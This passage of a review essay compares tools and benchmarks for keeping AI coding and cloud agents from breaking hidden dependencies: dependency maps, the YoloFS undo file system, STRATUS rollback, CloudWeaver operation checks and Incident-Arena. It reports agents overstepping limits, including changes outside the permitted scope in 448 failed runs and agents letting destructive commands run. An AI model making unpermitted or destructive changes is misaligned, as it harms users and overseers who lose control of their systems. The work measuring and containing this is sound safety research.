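| The test exercises the code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| The test's file depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
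| The code is one to three calls away | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If a test has several links, only the highest score counts. The list normally stops at 50 tests. The researchers set the numbers by judgement and then adjusted them by trial and error, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance that the test will fail. The agent receives only a text file that pairs source files with test files, and short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

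The main experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. Each task comes with tests that passed before the fix and should still pass after it. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model compressed to run on consumer hardware, attempted every task under three conditions.

| | No extra help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
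| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

With the map, the agent broke 72% fewer tests in total, and its worst patches broke fewer tests than before. But the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Because the agent submitted fewer patches overall, the share that broke something rose slightly, from 30% to 34%.

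Two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 tests that the map appears to have kept from breaking. Without help, the agent broke all 322 tests in one task and all 80 in the other. With the map, it broke 12 in the first and submitted no patch for the second. In the other 98 tasks, the agent broke 160 tests without help and 143 with the map.

The finding that test-first instructions do harm also depends on a few patches. Three patches to the web framework Django broke all 603 of their tests, and in two of those tasks the agent without instructions had submitted no patch. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions left less room for code in the small model's limited context and led it to attempt more ambitious changes. This explanation is plausible, but three patches are weak evidence for it.

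The researchers interpret the extra empty patches as sensible caution, since the agent held back when the map showed a risk. Giving up on a risky change may well be right, but any tool can reduce damage by making an agent do less, so a comparison like this one also has to count the lost work.

In all three conditions, every patch that broke a working test also failed to solve its task. A developer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have rejected every harmful patch. The experiment therefore can't show how much the map helps with hidden dependencies, where the requested change usually works but something else breaks.

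In a second experiment with 25 tasks, another small model broke no tests with or without the map. The researchers left frontier models for future work. A stronger agent might find the relevant tests by itself, so the map would add little. For comparison, the DepUpgrader instructions only slightly improved GPT-5.5's results on package upgrades.

Even a perfect map of this kind would include only dependents with tests in the same repository, so it would leave out the finance team's dashboard. For the dependents it does include, the map can turn breakage that would have gone unnoticed into a failed test, which the agent can then repair.

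### Showing an agent what its command did

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent see and reverse the effects of each command. The agent works on what looks like an ordinary disk, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files. A table maps each path to a changed file in a separate store, an original file, or nothing. If the agent deletes `report.csv`, the table marks that path as empty, and the original stays on the disk.

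YoloFS also writes every change to a journal and adds a marker after each command. It can use the entries between two markers to list the files that a command created, changed, renamed or deleted. To undo a command, YoloFS rebuilds the table as it was at an earlier marker. It keeps the abandoned changes, so an agent can reverse a mistaken undo. The agent can't commit its changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them.

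The researchers tested this on 11 tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. In each, the user asked for a routine task, such as running a code style checker, but the command also deleted or overwrote files. The tasks had four levels of opacity, based on how hard it was to foresee the damage by reading the code.

| What the agent could read beforehand | Tasks | Harm reversed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
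| One script that shows the effect | 3 | 2 |
| A build file that calls a second script | 3 | 2 |
| A chain of three or more steps | 2 | 2 |
| A compiled program without its source code | 3 | 2 |

Without YoloFS, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it reversed the harm in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. Opacity made no visible difference, probably because YoloFS lists the changed files however the command produced them. But there were only two or three tasks at each level of opacity, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

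The protection didn't slow ordinary work. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks, compared with 98% without it, and needed the user's permission less than half as often.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but thought it was normal for a deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which the agent judged safe. A repair program reset two configuration files, and the agent mistook the new contents for the expected fixes. YoloFS still held these changes back, so the user could have rejected them.

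In the eight successes, the agent only had to notice that an effect didn't fit the command's purpose. A code formatter shouldn't delete documentation, so the agent could recognise the harm without knowing who needed it.

A hidden dependency often provides no such clue. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old exports, and it deletes the file from which the accountant copies her quarterly figures. YoloFS lists one deleted file, which matches the request. The agent now knows the change x but no more about D(x), the dependents that x can affect. The user sees the same list and may not know about the accountant either.

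YoloFS should therefore help most when a command does more than the agent intended. In the September accident with 614 junctions, a similar file system for Windows could have listed the unexpected deletions and kept the original files. A long list may be harder to judge than the handful of changes in the experiment, but 48,218 unexpected deletions would have been hard to miss.

Holding changes back also hides broken dependencies until the user commits, because other programs still see the original files. The accountant's export disappears only after the commit, and YoloFS keeps the originals only until then. If she complains two months later, the user needs an ordinary backup to restore it. Keeping deleted files for a full quarter after each commit would solve this, but it would use more disk space.

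### Undoing a failed repair

Undo can also help an agent do its own job. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services without human help. Before attempting a repair, the system records the state of the service. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, after which the system compares the severity of the problem before and after:

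severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

STRATUS keeps a repair if the severity of the problem hasn't risen. Otherwise it undoes the commands in reverse order, and the agent tries something else. STRATUS forbids actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead.

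A completed repair attempt can never leave the severity higher than it was at the start, because the system reverses any attempt that raised it. This guarantee requires a perfect undo and only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo isn't always possible, for example when an action has affected something outside the system.

STRATUS, running on GPT-4o (a model from 2024), solved nine of 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Retrying without undo therefore solved just one more problem than a single attempt, apparently because each failed repair left the service harder to fix. This is consistent with Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, where agents that tried to repair their work without knowing what was wrong caused more regressions.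 But the STRATUS experiment counted successful repairs and didn't measure whether undo prevented damage to other programs.

The severity formula can also miss such damage. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a service has three alerts, one broken guarantee and one unhealthy machine, for a severity of 5. The agent changes a database setting. The old problems disappear, one new alert appears, and the severity falls to 1, so STRATUS keeps the change even though something new has broken. If the change also stops a nightly export that nobody monitors, that failure adds nothing to the score, and the export may not be due until hours after the comparison.

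### Checking an operation before it runs

YoloFS and STRATUS deal with a harmful change after the agent has made it. CloudWeaver, which Li and colleagues presented in July 2026, is meant to stop conflicting cloud operations before they happen. It keeps one shared graph of a company's cloud resources, with arrows showing, for example, which network a server belongs to or which server a disk is attached to. The graph also records who owns each resource and why people or agents changed it. Each agent sees only the part that its permissions allow.

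When an agent sends a request to the cloud provider, CloudWeaver intercepts it and goes through these steps:

1. It translates the request into a proposed change to the graph and checks that the change is valid in the agent's own view.
2. It works out which resources the change has to lock and what limited capacity it needs, such as one of two places for attaching a shared disk.
3. It checks the proposal against the latest version of the shared graph, takes the locks and reserves the capacity.
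4. If another operation is in the way, it delays or rejects the request and reports which resource is in conflict and what the other agent is trying to do.
5. Otherwise, it forwards the request and updates the graph with the provider's reply.

For example, one agent may be starting a server in a *subnet*, a section of a private network, when another agent tries to delete that subnet. Deletion requires an exclusive lock on the subnet, and CloudWeaver does not grant one while the server is starting. Once the server is running, an arrow in the graph from the server to the subnet records the dependency, even if the agents belong to different teams.

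The evaluation consists of six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, sent in three sessions. Two of them add subnets to the same network, which Azure doesn't allow at the same time. Running all six one after another took 33.0 seconds. Starting each one as soon as its explicit prerequisites were ready took 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one of the two subnets. With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded in 25.6 seconds.

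This shows that CloudWeaver can avoid one kind of collision without making unrelated operations wait. It isn't evidence that agents break less, because no agent took part and the rejected request had done no harm. The researchers call it a preliminary validation.

CloudWeaver could also have missed the finance team's nightly job. The temporary server doesn't exist in the afternoon, so the graph doesn't link it to the security group that the agent wants to replace. CloudWeaver's locks also last only as long as the operations they protect. To prevent the failure, the graph would have to keep links to resources that no longer exist, or the finance team would have to declare the link.

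### The case for better information

Some of these results support giving agents more information and letting them decide what to do. A rule can only block or permit a change, but an agent that knows a revenue report reads a column can update the report when it changes the column. Agents can also check the long lists of doubtful entries that broad dependency maps produce.

In several experiments, agents did better when they could see the effects of their actions. One model let hidden damage happen in 10 of 11 tasks when it saw only the commands' output, but reversed it in eight when it also saw the changed files. Gupta and colleagues' agents were up to seven times as successful when they could read a log of every database field that had changed. Agents repairing drift did better with a short list of the remaining differences than with Terraform's full plan, so the form of the information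 matters as well as the amount.

However, most of this evidence concerns what a command changed rather than what depends on the thing it changed. Of these experiments, only *TDAD* gave agents a map of dependents before they submitted a change, and the agents produced almost as many harmful patches with the map as without it.

Better information should help most with overlooked dependents, because a good map saves the agent from having to search for them. It helps with dependents in other teams' systems only if somebody publishes the information, and with the accountant only if somebody adds her to the map.

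### The case for enforcement by the platform

Li and colleagues argue that the cloud platform should coordinate changes, because even a much better model can only reason from the information available to it. A rule in the platform also applies equally to every agent and engineer. If AWS blocks the deletion of a security group that a running server uses, it doesn't matter whether the agent checked for the server. Instructions are less reliable, since agents sometimes ignore or lose them.

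Undo, unlike maps and checks, doesn't require anyone to know what depends on the change. When the accountant complains that her file is missing, the administrator can restore it without having known that she used it. In principle, undo can therefore help with all three kinds of hidden dependency.

A platform can block a harmful change only if it has a record of the dependency that the change would break. CloudFormation, for example, protects links that other teams have declared, but not a script that has a resource's identifier hard-coded in it.

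Undo can't recall an email or reverse a payment that somebody has already spent. It also has to remain available until someone notices the damage, which could take a quarter or a year, and by then people may have built new work on the changed data. Some legitimate tasks, such as erasing a former customer's personal details, are meant to be irreversible. If a platform forbade every action it couldn't undo, as STRATUS does, a person would have to do those tasks.

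There is also little evidence from real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability and scale, notes that the evidence for practices such as verifying an agent's actions and allowing rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### The case for waiting for stronger models

Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these experiments. A stronger agent could search the code, read the query logs, ask the finance team whether it uses a column, and propose a short shutdown if nobody knows. It would in effect build its own dependency map, limited to the change at hand and more up to date than one a tool built last month. Skilled administrators already work this way. On this view, agents will soon not need a special tool for finding related tests, just as a good programmer doesn't need a list of them.

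In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested current models on a related job. They planted faults in three running business applications and gave agents an hour to repair them while simulated users kept sending requests. Hidden checks then measured whether the service had recovered, whether the repair survived a restart, and whether the agent had made only changes the task permitted. Ten models attempted 20 tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, in 3,000 total runs.

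The newest models did much better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of its runs and Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, or about 64% at its best setting. Stronger models may also make fewer changes outside the permitted list. Opus 5 made such changes in a quarter to a third of its failed runs, or roughly 16% to 21% of all its runs. Astra made them in about a tenth of its failed runs, or roughly 4% of all its runs.

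But more thinking by the same model helped little. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the average pass rate of eight models rose by 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while the cost of a run more than doubled. Agents also spoiled repairs that were already correct. Among runs where the agent completed every step of the reference repair, 70% passed if it made no other changes, and 53% passed if it kept making changes.

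Across all the models, 448 of 1,948 failed runs included a change that the task didn't permit. In 261 of these, the agent changed a part of the system other than the one with the fault. These changes may not have broken anything, and the agents couldn't see the checks that would penalise them. But changing a second subsystem to repair the first could cause an outage if there is a hidden dependency between the second and something else.

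Other benchmarks suggest that current agents are far from reliable. Fu and colleagues cite a test of database repairs in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system safely fixed 17.9%. In Cuadron and Gupta's coding benchmark, Opus 5.5 had the best record but still caused a regression in more than a fifth of its attempts.

Stronger models should improve fastest at finding overlooked dependents, because that takes only a better search. They still can't read a repository they have no permission to open, but they can work out that another team probably uses a table and ask. When a dependent isn't recorded anywhere, a strong model might infer from a file's name and date that somebody collects it every quarter. It couldn't be sure, so it should move the file instead of deleting it, which helps only if the system lets it move the file back.

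An experiment could measure how much a frontier model still needs dependency maps and undo. Researchers would give a weak and a strong model the same changes to make, with the map and the undo each switched on or off, in a system that contained all three kinds of hidden dependent. If the strong model broke equally few overlooked dependents with and without the map, it wouldn't need the map for those. The test would have to run for a simulated quarter to catch damage that appears late, such as a missing file that an accountant needs only once a quarter.
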